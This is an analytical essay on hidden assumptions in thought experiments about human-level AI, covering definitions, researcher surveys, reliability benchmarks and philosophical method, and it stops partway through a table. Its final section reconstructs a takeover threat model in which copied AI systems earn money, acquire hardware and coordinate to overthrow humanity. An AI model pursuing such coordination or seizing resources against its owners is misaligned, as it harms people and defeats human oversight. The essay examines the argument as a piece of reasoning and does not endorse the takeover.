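# Hidden assumptions in thought experiments that stipulate human-level AI

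## What it means to assume human-level AI

Human-level AI is an AI system that matches human ability over some range of tasks. Researchers have treated it as a goal of their field since at least the 1955 plans for the Dartmouth conference (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024, *Unsocial Intelligence*). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, often means the same thing, though some writers mean more by it and some less. Forecasters, economists, philosophers and safety researchers suppose that such a system exists and ask how it would affect wages, the pace of research or the people who come to rely on it.

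Here is a short argument of this kind.

Premise 1: An insurer can rent an AI system that does every task of a claims handler as well as a competent human does, at the same price.

Premise 2: An employer who swaps a worker for an equally good one at the same price is no worse off.

Conclusion: The insurer can replace all four hundred of its claims handlers and be no worse off.

Premise 1 specifies how well the system handles a claim and what it costs. It does not specify whether the insurer would have four hundred different systems or one system running four hundred times, whether anyone can dismiss or sue the system after a wrongful refusal, how it would read a badly worded memo from head office, or whether it has aims of its own. Premise 2 sounds obvious because everybody knows roughly what else to expect from a human worker. If one system were running four hundred times, a misreading of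 a single policy clause would appear in every branch on the same morning. Perhaps the insurer could tolerate that, but premise 1 does not establish that it could.

A thought experiment is an imagined case used to support or test a claim. A stipulation is a feature of the case that its author fixes by saying so. It needs no evidence inside the case, so pointing out that no such system is on sale does not refute premise 1. Parity is equality with humans in a named respect, here quality of work and price. A trait is any feature of the worker or system other than its skill at tasks, such as whether an owner can copy it or a court can punish it.

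Authors make two kinds of mistake about the non-human traits of a human-level AI. They import a trait when they rely on one that the stipulation never stated. For example, someone who supposes one human-level AI researcher and, a paragraph later, has a million of them at work has imported copyability. Authors can also drop a trait, which means ignoring one the system would have and reasoning as if it were a person, as happens with the four hundred copies in the insurer's argument. Both mistakes are easy to miss because readers fill the gaps in an imagined case with what they know about people.

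Skill itself needs more pinning down than the phrase "human-level" provides.

### Which humans, which tasks, what price

A system could match the median adult, a trained professional or the best person alive, and these would be very different systems. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of six levels, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* lists as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A Competent system equals at least the median skilled adult, an Expert system the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso system the 99th. In conversation, people could use "human-level" for any of these three levels.

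Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, doubts that comparison with humans can define anything. People differ by education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to include, how to combine abilities, or how much time and equipment to allow. Majumdar concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and not a basis for a theory. This seems too strong for practical arguments. A hospital that asks whether a system reads X-rays as well as its own radiologists has a good comparison class because it has named the people and the task, which is roughly what Majumdar demands.

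"Human-level" also leaves open how many humans the AI is being compared with. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object that human intelligence is social and collective, so a comparison with one isolated individual leaves much of it out. An argument about AI outcompeting a company or taking over a science needs to assume parity with an organised group of people, not just with one clever member of it.

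Definitions differ just as much over which tasks count. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. The DeepMind ladder leaves out physical tasks, and Scientific American describes a similar shift in common usage, towards what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that each of these choices expresses a view about which work is valuable, even when it is presented as a technical matter. The choice also affects which conclusions follow. A system that can do only computer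 work does not support a conclusion about all wages, because it cannot do the physical work of plumbers and nurses.

Even with a fixed list of tasks, it can be unclear what counts as doing them. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page by a research group that studies the future of AI, describes hypothetical machines that replace every hairdresser while giving slightly worse haircuts at a very low price. If such machines do not count as human-level, AI could replace all human workers without ever reaching human level. If they do count, it is hard to say where to draw the line, since many ordinary machines already produce things that buyers prefer to the handmade version.

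Human-level AI can also differ in price. Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, separates a machine that reproduces human cognitive behaviour at any cost from one that does so for what a human costs. Engineers could plausibly build the expensive machine years before the affordable one, and people often imagine the two arriving together only because they lack words for the difference. AI Impacts gives the example of a system that costs ten billion dollars a year to run. Such a system would matter a great deal for how the public reacts to human-level AI, or for whether an AI might seize resources by illicit means, but it would not affect the labour market. Arguments about unemployment, very fast economic growth or AI companies ramping up their own research depend on the affordable kind.

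Surveys of AI researchers show how much the meaning of human-level AI depends on wording. The 2016 and 2022 surveys that AI Impacts describes asked about "high-level machine intelligence", reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. This standard is well beyond parity with humans, and the jury exception excludes one trait, legal standing, from the comparison.

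*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports the 2023 round of the survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Some estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others estimated when all occupations would become fully automatable. Both questions required machines to do the work better and more cheaply than humans. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, and a 10% chance by 2027 and 2037 respectively. These forecasts are now dated, but the 69-year gap is still instructive. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job. The word "occupation" may have led respondents to consider things besides skill, such as trust, responsibility and physical presence, despite the instructions, though the figures alone cannot confirm this.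 An author who uses the 2047 date to argue that paid work will end is relying on the question about tasks, which gave an earlier date than the question about occupations.

### Why an evenly matched AI is an unlikely case

Most thought experiments about human-level AI assume a system roughly as capable as a person. Grace argued in 2015 that we should not expect such a system, because the first AI to be at least human-level at everything would be what people ordinarily think of as extremely superhuman. She reasoned that AI skills develop at different rates, so by the time the slowest skill reaches human level, the fastest will be far beyond it. For example, a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been far better than any person at arithmetic.

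The strength of this argument depends on how unevenly skills develop. If AI reached human level at every skill within the same few months, it would end up only slightly better than humans at any of them. If it reached human level at coding fifteen years before it could judge a tricky social situation as well as a person, its coding would have improved for another fifteen years by the time it matched humans at everything. A developer could still build an AI that matches humans at every skill without exceeding them at any by holding a system back, and a philosopher can stipulate one. But conclusions drawn from it apply to a machine that ordinary development would be unlikely to produce.

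AI Impacts rejects a looser reading of "human-level" as "competitive with a human", meaning better at some things, worse at others, and about as useful overall. A laboratory may value a microscope more than an extra worker, but nobody means a microscope when they talk about human-level AI. Being as valuable to an employer as a person does not imply agency, broad cognitive ability, or a tendency to put people out of work. AI Impacts also warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true of a system that still lacks some human ability, if that ability doesn't matter for the prediction, which is a reason not to wait for the full set of skills. For example, an AI that cannot make coffee could still automate AI research.

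Part of the trouble with the term "human-level AI" is that it suggests a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes and then criticises the usual version of this scale, which runs from narrow AI through a roughly human-level AGI to superintelligence. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn from text to predict the next word) were general and barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who adopted the term AGI early on, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". On this view, there is no particular reason for a developing technology to pause there.

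### Average and worst-case performance

Two workers with the same average performance can differ greatly in their worst performance. Majumdar captures this difference with two measures. Let Π be the score a system gets on a task. The average measure is the expected value of Π over tasks drawn from some collection. The worst-case measure is the highest score θ for which P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, meaning the score the system reaches on all but a small share δ of the tasks. Suppose a system scores 1 on 97% of tasks and 0 on the rest, while a clerk scores 0.9 on all of them. The system has the higher average, 0.97 to 0.90. But with δ at 1%, the clerk's worst-case score is 0.9 and the system's is 0. Whether the system counts as "human-level" therefore depends on whether occasional severe failures are acceptable in the job.

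In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in current models. The Google team wrote questions that people find easy and that at least one AI model had got wrong during testing. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times. From these answers the team calculated single-try accuracy and a much stricter figure, the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it tries each of a family's four questions four times.

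The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries. On the strict measure, which required consistency, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models on single tries became large on the strict measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict measure.

Some drop is expected because sixteen successes are harder to get than one. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that because their errors cluster. A model that fails a question tends to fail it again, and across all eighteen models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries. This clustering helps anyone who can identify those questions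 in advance, but it makes asking again less useful.

The 85.8% does not show that the models are below human level, because there is no human figure to compare with the strict score. Nobody asked the human raters to answer sixteen times, and people also get bored and make mistakes. Four people tried each original question without tools, and their individual accuracy on the questions kept for the final test was 90.8%. The best models beat that on single tries, even though the team had kept only questions that most of the raters solved and at least one model had got wrong. This comparison is loose, because the people saw only the originals and the models also answered the variants.

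People and models differ in which kinds of question they get wrong. Kelly and colleagues ranked the kinds by difficulty for each group, using a larger pool of candidate questions for the people. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions and best on visual ones. The order was reversed for the models, and across nineteen finer categories the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. The models also shared some blind spots. In one family of spatial questions, fifteen of the eighteen models failed the same variant. These results, from late 2026, support Grace's premise about uneven skills. The same paper reports that models miscount mugs, although it opens with AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

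### The 2026 dispute over whether human-level AI already exists

In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment for *Nature* that current language models already have human-level intelligence. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen was lead author, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. Erika Johnson reports for the university that they define general intelligence by breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by depth within them. They say it does not require perfection or mastery of every task, since no individual person has either. They also say it does not require working like a brain or having a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was not considered less intelligent for it.

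As evidence, they offer a series of rising standards: adequate conversation, then expert work such as gold-medal olympiad performance and PhD-level problems, then revolutionary discoveries that few humans ever make. They argue that current models meet the first two, and that nobody asks more of a person before calling them intelligent. Models do invent facts, but so do people when they have false memories.

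Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that success on tests is not general intelligence. Developers can train on the tests or on similar data, and very different processes can produce similar answers. In their best example, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final verdicts often agreed, so a test that scored only the verdicts would rate the two groups about equal. But when evidence was limited, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, citing the consequences of being wrong, while the models tended to give a firm verdict anyway.

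Other parts of their case are weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption would explain a low figure just as well as low ability would. They also play down AI's mathematical results as recombining known techniques on sometimes obscure problems, but the Navier–Stokes work has made that view hard to defend. Their complaint about reliability has held up better, given the gap that Kelly and colleagues found.

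Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, also replying in *Nature*, objects to the comparison itself. Vannacci argues that the original comment treats people and language models as two black boxes to judge by their outputs, whereas engineers built the models and know that they work by statistical prediction of text, which explains the outputs without appeal to intelligence. But a complete account of how neurons produce speech would not show that people lack intelligence. And knowing a model's training objective is far from knowing how it solves a problem. Bergen, who co-wrote the original comment, says that "we do not understand why we were successful".

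The argument resumed in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard connecting software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone who stipulates "an AI that matches humans on this test" therefore has to say whether the AI's reasoning is preserved between requests.

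*Turing cycles* (2026), a response to the *Nature* comment, criticizes the question more than the answer, because human-level intelligence involves many abilities and the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. That is fair, but the two camps also disagree about whether general intelligence requires goals and autonomy, which matters for thought experiments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count persistent goals and autonomous, goal-directed behaviour among the requirements. Chen and colleagues hold that autonomy adds nothing to a system's intelligence, though it makes careful design more urgent. If an author stipulates human-level AI in Chen and colleagues' sense, the system may have no lasting goals at all. In Quattrociocchi and colleagues' sense, it has them by definition, and the definition already supplies part of the argument that it might pursue those goals against its owners' wishes.

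### Traits on which software differs from people

Goals are the clearest example of a trait that people assume without noticing when they stipulate human-level intelligence. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) argue that writers on AI often conflate human intelligence with human psychology, which includes motivation. People have both, but in deep learning systems, they argue, the motivation belongs to the user and the trainer. They add that a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death. Someone who stipulates only that an AI reasons as well as a person, but then describes it as dreading being switched off, has therefore also assumed that it has a human-like psychology.

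The table covers motives and six other traits in which equally skilled software would or could differ from a human worker. Each is a separate choice for anyone designing a thought experiment.

| Trait | Human worker | Software of equal skill |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One person in one place; training another takes years | Anyone with the trained model and enough chips can run many instances at once |
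| Speed | Varies within a narrow range; needs sleep | Depends on hardware and budget; may be much faster than a person, or slower |
| Editing | Others can teach or persuade, with uncertain results | Developers can retrain it or rewrite its standing instructions |
| Shared memory | Learns alone and tells colleagues slowly | Instances can read the same stored notes; without storage, each may start afresh |
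| Pausing | Nobody can stop a person and resume later from the same state | An operator can stop it, save its state and restart it, or return it to an earlier version |
| Legal status | Holds rights, signs contracts, can face a court | Somebody owns or rents it, and any penalty falls on people or companies |
| Motives | Pay, pride, fear, loyalty, boredom | Depend on training and instructions; Dietrich and colleagues locate them in the user and trainer |

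## How unstated traits enter and leave a thought experiment

Few authors make all of these choices, and none could settle everything a description leaves open. A paragraph about an imagined case specifies perhaps twenty facts about a world that has endlessly many. Readers supply the rest, mostly without noticing, and they usually supply much the same things, so authors can write very little. Philosophers have studied how this works and how it fails, mainly through a story about a man and his colleague's Ford.

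### The Ford case

Many philosophers once held that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples, and Malmgren (2011), in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements*, retells one of them. Smith has seen Jones drive a Ford to work and remembers that Jones always drove one. He concludes that Jones owns a Ford, and therefore that someone in the office does. But a thief has taken Jones's Ford, and Jones is driving a rented one. Brown, who works in the same office, does own a Ford. Smith's belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is therefore true and justified, but he doesn't seem to know it, because he is right by luck.

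To write this as an argument, let G(x, p) mean that person x is related to proposition p in the way the text describes for Smith, JTB(x, p) that x has a justified true belief that p, and K(x, p) that x knows that p. The sign ◇ means "possibly" and □ means "necessarily".

1. ◇∃x∃p G(x, p). Someone could be in Smith's position.
2. □∀x∀p (G(x, p) → (JTB(x, p) ∧ ¬K(x, p))). Necessarily, anyone in that position has a justified true belief without knowledge.
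3. So ◇∃x∃p (JTB(x, p) ∧ ¬K(x, p)). Justified true belief without knowledge is possible.

The argument is valid, but premise 2 is false. It covers every possible world that fits the text, so a single exception makes it false. Suppose Smith took LSD this morning, knows that he did, and remembers hallucinating on it before. Every sentence of the story is still true, but his belief is no longer justified. Or suppose Brown, who never lies, has told Smith about his own Ford. Then Smith knows after all. *Getting Gettier Straight*, by Saint-Germier, gives both examples and calls such a world a deviant realizer of a description, meaning a possible world in which the description is true but at least one of the judgments its author wanted from readers is not.

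Nobody thinks the LSD version refutes Gettier, and anyone who raised it as a serious objection would have misunderstood the story. Sękowski, in *Thought Experiments, Semantic Intuitions and the Overlooked Interpretative Procedure*, therefore divides the evaluation of a thought experiment into two stages. Readers first work out which situations the author was describing, and only then judge whether Smith has knowledge in them. The first stage is easy to overlook in Smith's case because it takes so little effort.

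### An AI that can do anything a remote worker can do

A thought experiment might stipulate an AI that can do anything a remote worker can do, with the intended conclusion that a firm can give it a remote worker's job and carry on as before. But suppose the vendor replaces the system every six weeks with a new version that treats the firm's customers a little differently. Or suppose the same system also works for the firm's main competitor and stores its notes on both firms in one place. The AI fits the description in both cases, but the firm can't carry on as before.

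These cases are logically like the LSD and the honest Brown, but they are not strange. Vendors update software all the time and sell it to more than one customer, so someone who raises either point has understood the story. If anything, the intended case is the odd one, because it requires software that stays the same for years and works for a single client. Grace's doubt about evenly matched skills seems to apply to traits too, because a developer would have to go out of its way to build a system that resembles an employee in all of them.

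An author could try to close the gaps by adding detail. Saint-Germier recounts how the philosophers Thomas Grundmann and Joachim Horvath did this for the Ford story. They added that Smith's belief is justified, that his inference from Jones's Ford is his only justification for it, and that if he knows, he knows only because of the facts described. The last clause excludes every other source of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* expresses doubt that every thought experiment can be repaired this way, and the remote worker example supports that doubt. The equivalent clause there would be "and in all other respects it is like a human remote worker".

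Ichikawa and Jarvis (2007), in *Thought-experiment intuitions and truth in fiction*, report Timothy Williamson's worry about clauses of this sort. If an author adds that things are otherwise as one would expect, it is no longer obvious that the whole description is possible, because the expectations might not all be consistent. In Smith's case this is a technicality. But a human remote worker can resign, inherit a house and catch flu, and a firm cannot rent something with those traits from a software vendor. The catch-all clause either turns the system back into a person or makes the description inconsistent. So the author has to consider the traits one at a time, or at least those that affect the conclusion.

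### How readers fill the gaps

Saint-Germier draws on the study of ordinary conversation to explain how readers fill gaps. People who hear that Alice finished writing a paper and went to the pub assume that she finished the paper first. Saint-Germier borrows two rules of thumb from the linguist Stephen Levinson. From the first, "What isn't said isn't," readers infer that Brown didn't tell Smith about his car, because the author would have mentioned it. From the second, "What is simply described is stereotypically exemplified," they infer that Smith can trust his eyes, as ordinary office workers can. Together the rules exclude the deviant versions of the Ford story, and readers need no training in philosophy to apply them.

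The same rules are much less reliable when applied to the AI remote worker. A reader who follows "What isn't said isn't" will assume there are no new versions every six weeks, because nobody mentioned them, and will also drop every other non-human trait the author left out. The rule about stereotypes has a different problem, because readers have two stereotypes to choose from. The typical remote worker is a person with a laptop. For many people, the typical AI comes from film and is tireless, literal-minded and possibly scheming. Even careful readers will probably drop non-human traits if they start from the worker and add unstated ones if they start from the AI.

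In the philosophy of fiction, Stokke's *Fiction and Importation* uses "importation" for the way audiences include information in a story beyond what the narrator explicitly states. Stokke distinguishes this from generation, by which more becomes true in a fiction than its text makes explicit. Importation concerns what the audience takes to be true according to the narrator. A reader may therefore picture the AI remote worker as a plotting machine even if the author neither wrote nor meant anything that implies it.

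Gutzmann and Turgay (2023), in *Fictional import*, distinguish several directions of import, including from reality into fiction and from one fiction into another. They add that readers must keep track of where an imported proposition came from, since a later statement in the story may conflict with it and delete it. This is good advice for thought experiments too, because a reader who forgets that an AI's plotting came from a film will defend it as part of the case when asked for evidence, instead of striking it out.

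In this wider sense, people also import human traits. A reader who pictures the system logging off at six has imported a fact about office workers. In arguments about human-level AI, however, logging off counts as a dropped trait. The distinction matters because an author has to justify an imported trait but restore a dropped one.

### What the verdict claims

Smith does not exist, so the sentence "Smith has a justified true belief but does not know" cannot be true taken literally. Philosophers disagree about what people who accept it are claiming, and their answers have different consequences when the character is a machine.

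Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), takes the verdict to be a claim about what would happen, namely that if someone were in Smith's position, that person would have a justified true belief without knowledge. Such a claim concerns only the nearest possible cases, those that differ least from the actual world, and in these, office workers have not usually taken LSD before work. Malmgren replies by supposing that she has an actual uncle Smith who fits the text exactly but has good reason to think that he hallucinates Fords. The nearest case would then be deviant and Williamson's claim would be false, yet nobody who heard about the uncle would take back the verdict on the story. Ichikawa and Jarvis make much the same objection. Williamson answers that people ought to take it back, and that they refuse because they dislike admitting mistakes. Malmgren finds this ad hoc, since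 Williamson trusts the same people's sense of what is deviant when the deviant case is far-fetched.

Malmgren has the stronger argument about Ford owners, but Williamson's stern answer is right for forecasts about AI. Suppose a consultant says that a firm with an AI remote worker would carry on as before, but the first systems that can do the job change every six weeks and upset the customers. The consultant can't dismiss these systems as deviant, because the claim was about what would happen. On Williamson's account, facts about how companies build and sell software partly determine which traits the imagined system has, even if the author never mentions them. An unstated trait is therefore legitimate only if the facts support it.

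A world with an AI that can do all remote work may differ from ours in many ways, and people can reasonably disagree about which differences are small. Geddes, in *Judgments about Thought Experiments*, develops a variant of Williamson's proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises this variant as a claim about what would normally be so. It protects the Ford verdict from the case involving the uncle, because that case is not normal. But people have had very little time to learn what is normal for a machine that does all the work of office workers, whom they have known for a long time.

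Ichikawa and Jarvis compare a thought experiment to a piece of fiction, in which more is true in the story than the text states. In their example, a professor tells his class about Joe, who reads a slow clock and is right by luck about how long he has before an appointment. The text does not mention how many eyes the student Brian has, but in the story he has two. The story also excludes a wall of other clocks that all show different times, which would leave Joe's belief unjustified, even though the text does not exclude it. Readers grasp everything that is true in the story as a whole, then judge that, necessarily, if things are like that, someone has a justified true belief without knowledge. On this account the verdict is a necessary truth, although readers needed some ordinary knowledge of the world to work out the story.

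Dohrn (2016), in *Fiction and thought experiment*, objects that fiction is not guaranteed to respect the standards of philosophy, or even to be coherent. This may not matter much with human characters. Ichikawa and Jarvis point out that people regularly imagine the same story from the same text, which is how they come to share intuitions so easily. That agreement is much harder to count on when the character is an AI remote worker. One reader might imagine a system that logs off at night, while another imagines one that rewrites its own code. Each may judge their own version of the story correctly without either judgment applying to a system that anyone will actually rent.

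On Malmgren's own proposal, which is the most modest, the verdict is only that someone could be in Smith's position and have a justified true belief without knowledge, or ◇∃x∃p (G(x, p) ∧ JTB(x, p) ∧ ¬K(x, p)). One such case is enough to make this true, so neither the LSD nor the uncle matters, and the conclusion against the old theory of knowledge follows directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Geddes objects that this makes disagreement hard to explain, because someone who denies that Smith's belief is justified would be claiming only that some other case is possible, which is also true.

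Some arguments about AI only need to show that something is possible. For example, one coherent description of a system that has a lawyer's skill but doesn't want to be paid refutes the claim that any system with that skill must want to be paid, however unlikely such a system is. Forecasts and advice have to be about what would happen, or probably would. A board deciding whether to replace its firm's remote staff with AI learns nothing from the fact that the firm could gain or the fact that it could lose. Working out which is more likely brings back all the questions about what the system is like.

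### Critics and defenders of imaginary cases

Some philosophers think strange thought experiments do more harm than good. In *Real People* (1988), a book on personal identity, Kathleen Wilkes complained that philosophers who invent such cases leave the background conditions unstated. A philosopher who imagines people dividing like amoebas rarely says how often they divide or whether they can predict it. The answers would affect marriage, debt and punishment so deeply that our present way of telling who is who might no longer work.

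Jakob Elster argues in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011) that anyone who changes one thing in an imagined world must work out what else would change before trusting a reaction to the case. For instance, if a firm can rent an AI to check its invoices, fraudsters can rent one to forge them. An argument that adds the AI to an otherwise unchanged office leaves out these fraudsters.

Nobody can meet Elster's demand in full, and Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, gives a reason not to insist on it. A case is part of an argument, and critics should judge it by its role there. Dowding lists five roles: illustrating a point, serving as an analogy, being compared with another case, testing a general theory, and representing a structure. An illustration can have very little detail, because the argument doesn't rest on it. Gaps matter much more when the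 argument depends on the verdict about the case. Dowding agrees with the critics that fantastic cases are badly underspecified, and that readers are entitled to ask what else must differ from the actual world.

Even a case used only for its structure can depend on unstated traits. Dowding borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund about two doctors, Slice and Patch. If Slice operates and Patch sews up the wound, the patient lives. If only one acts, the result is worse than if neither does. Neither doctor has a duty to act unless the other is there, so the patient can die without either having failed in a duty. The details of the hospital are irrelevant as long as the outcomes keep their order. But if one AI system fills both roles, there may be only one agent, and it has plainly failed in its duty if the patient dies, even though the outcomes are the same as before.

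In *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments* (2016), James Wilson borrows two questions from experimental science, and Dowding uses both. Internal validity concerns whether a reaction to the case comes from the feature the author wanted to test. External validity concerns whether the result holds anywhere else. Wilson looks at sequences of cases that differ in one feature. Comparing such cases helps with internal validity much as a control group does.

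Dowding's account of the trolley problem gives an example of such a sequence. Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer it away from five people and towards one. She explained why this is permissible by distinguishing between avoiding injury and bringing aid. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, so that Foot's distinction no longer applied. Thomson still judged switching permissible, so the distinction could not have produced that verdict. Comparisons also remain useful when people disagree considerably about the cases. In experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene, about four-fifths of people approved of the bystander's switching the trolley, but fewer than a third approved of saving the five in the contrasting cases, and that difference needs explaining whoever is right about either case.

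A sequence for the remote worker could start with a person, then replace the person with software that has the same speed, memory and price and never changes version. If the verdict holds, the next case allows new versions. When the verdict changes, the trait that was just altered is the one it depended on. But Dowding warns that the order of the cases can influence people's reactions, and that a feature may have one effect alone and another in combination. Sequences also do little for external validity. Dowding says cases that stipulate certainty have poor external validity because nothing in the actual world is certain. A verdict about an AI that is certain never to leak a file does not carry over to a firm buying a real AI.

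John Norton, a philosopher of physics, holds that thought experiments are arguments with some picturesque detail added. An example from the Roman poet Lucretius, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), shows why this view is attractive. Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If it flies on, there was no edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond the supposed edge must have stopped it. He concluded that space has no edge and must therefore be infinite. Writing out the argument shows that it also needs the premise that anything finite has an edge. That premise is false, because a circle has a finite length and no edge, and space could be a three-dimensional version of one. The premise is easy to miss because the spear is so vivid.

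The usual objection to Norton is that people on opposite sides of a dispute can appeal to the same thought experiment. On Norton's view, if each side has its own argument, they are running different thought experiments and talking past each other. That seems wrong about some famous disputes in science but right about the two readers of the remote-worker sentence. Whether or not Norton's view holds for every thought experiment, people want to act on conclusions about AI, so it is fair to ask for the premises before they do.

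### When an unstated trait is a fault

Since every description leaves out almost everything, leaving a trait unstated cannot be a mistake in itself. It is a fault when three things are true together:

1. The conclusion changes without it.
2. The stipulation neither states nor entails it.
3. No separate evidence supports it.

An assumption is load-bearing if the conclusion changes without it. When an author has dropped a trait, the assumption to test is the human one that replaced it. A reader can usually check the conclusion and the stipulation from the text alone, but checking the evidence requires finding out how actual systems work.

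Some omissions are harmless. For example, an author might stipulate that an AI translates contracts as well as a firm's translator, at the same price, and conclude that the firm can have its contracts translated without employing one. The author doesn't mention whether an operator can pause the system halfway through a page and restart it a week later, but the conclusion is the same either way.

Suppose an author stipulates an AI that screens job applications as well as an experienced recruiter, then argues that because it is software, the firm can look up why it rejected each applicant and so explain every rejection. This import is harmful. The conclusion holds only if people can read the system's reasons, and matching a recruiter's skill does not entail that they can, since nobody can read a recruiter's reasons by examining the recruiter's brain. Being software does not entail it either,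 and Bergen's admission that researchers do not understand why language models succeeded suggests the opposite. The same author might have written that the system will get through ten thousand applications by morning. That is also an import, and an argument about deadlines would depend on it. But the author can defend it by pointing out that current models read far faster than people and by pricing the computing time.

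Leaving out a trait can look like common sense. A bank lets new payments clerks approve transfers alone once they have worked for six months without a serious error. An AI that is as good as a clerk has just done the same, so it seems the bank can let it approve transfers alone. This is right only if the worker in month seven is the one who passed the test. That is close enough to true of people, but a software vendor may have installed a new version on the first day of month seven, or somebody may have rewritten the AI's standing instructions overnight. The bank would then have six months of evidence about a system it no longer uses. Equal skill does not rule this out. A contract that freezes the version and a record of every change to the instructions would together supply the missing evidence, and the argument would then hold.

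The hardest fault to spot is a description of the AI that changes midway. For example, a thought experiment might stipulate an AI that serves a firm's oldest clients as well as the account manager who has known them for ten years does. Later it adds that the AI keeps nothing once a conversation is over, so it cannot leak the clients' secrets. It concludes that the firm can replace the account manager, serve its clients just as well and stop worrying about leaks. Each description might fit some system, but the service depends on remembering the clients and the secrecy depends on forgetting them. The conclusion assumes that one system does both, which matching an account manager does not entail and no evidence could establish. The author might reply that the system can reread the client's file before every call, but then the secrets are in the file, and the system can leak them during the call.

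## Copying: from one human-level system to a population

Copyability probably changes what a human-level AI could achieve more than any other difference between software and people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that even AI with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity, because it could be copied until it rivalled people in number. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had mostly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

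The first premise is that a developer builds an AI system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can do remotely on a computer.

The second premise is that training the human-level system takes so much more computing power than running it that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each with the amount used for training.

Premise 3 is that the copies could earn money to buy or rent more hardware and find ways to use hardware more efficiently, which might raise their number to billions.

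Premise 4: The copies coordinate with each other to try to overthrow humanity.

Premise 5: A population with human-like skills, roughly as large as humanity or larger, could succeed if it tried this.

Conclusion: Human-level AI could defeat humanity without ever becoming superintelligent.

Copying and coordination are not human traits, at least on this scale, but Karnofsky states both assumptions openly. He explains in premise 2 where the copies come from. He asks readers to grant premise 4 "for some weird reason" and leaves for later posts whether and why AI systems would do this. His conclusion is therefore about what the copies could do if they tried. He also raises the objection that people could switch off the servers, and replies that this would make a takeover harder but is not much comfort.

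### Three hundred million years of work

Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", which estimates how much computing power advanced AI will need, partly by comparison with the brain. He chose figures for an AI that arrives fairly early, around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. If the developer spreads this work over one year, it has a workforce of 300 million, more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

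In general, let T be the number of operations that training took, a the computing power available afterwards as a multiple of T, and r the operations per second that one copy needs. Then

years of work = aT ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ × r).

Karnofsky sets a at 1. The table shows what happens when the inputs change.

| Case | Operations available (aT) | Operations per second for one copy (r) | Years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
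| Karnofsky's inputs | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| Running cost ten times higher | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
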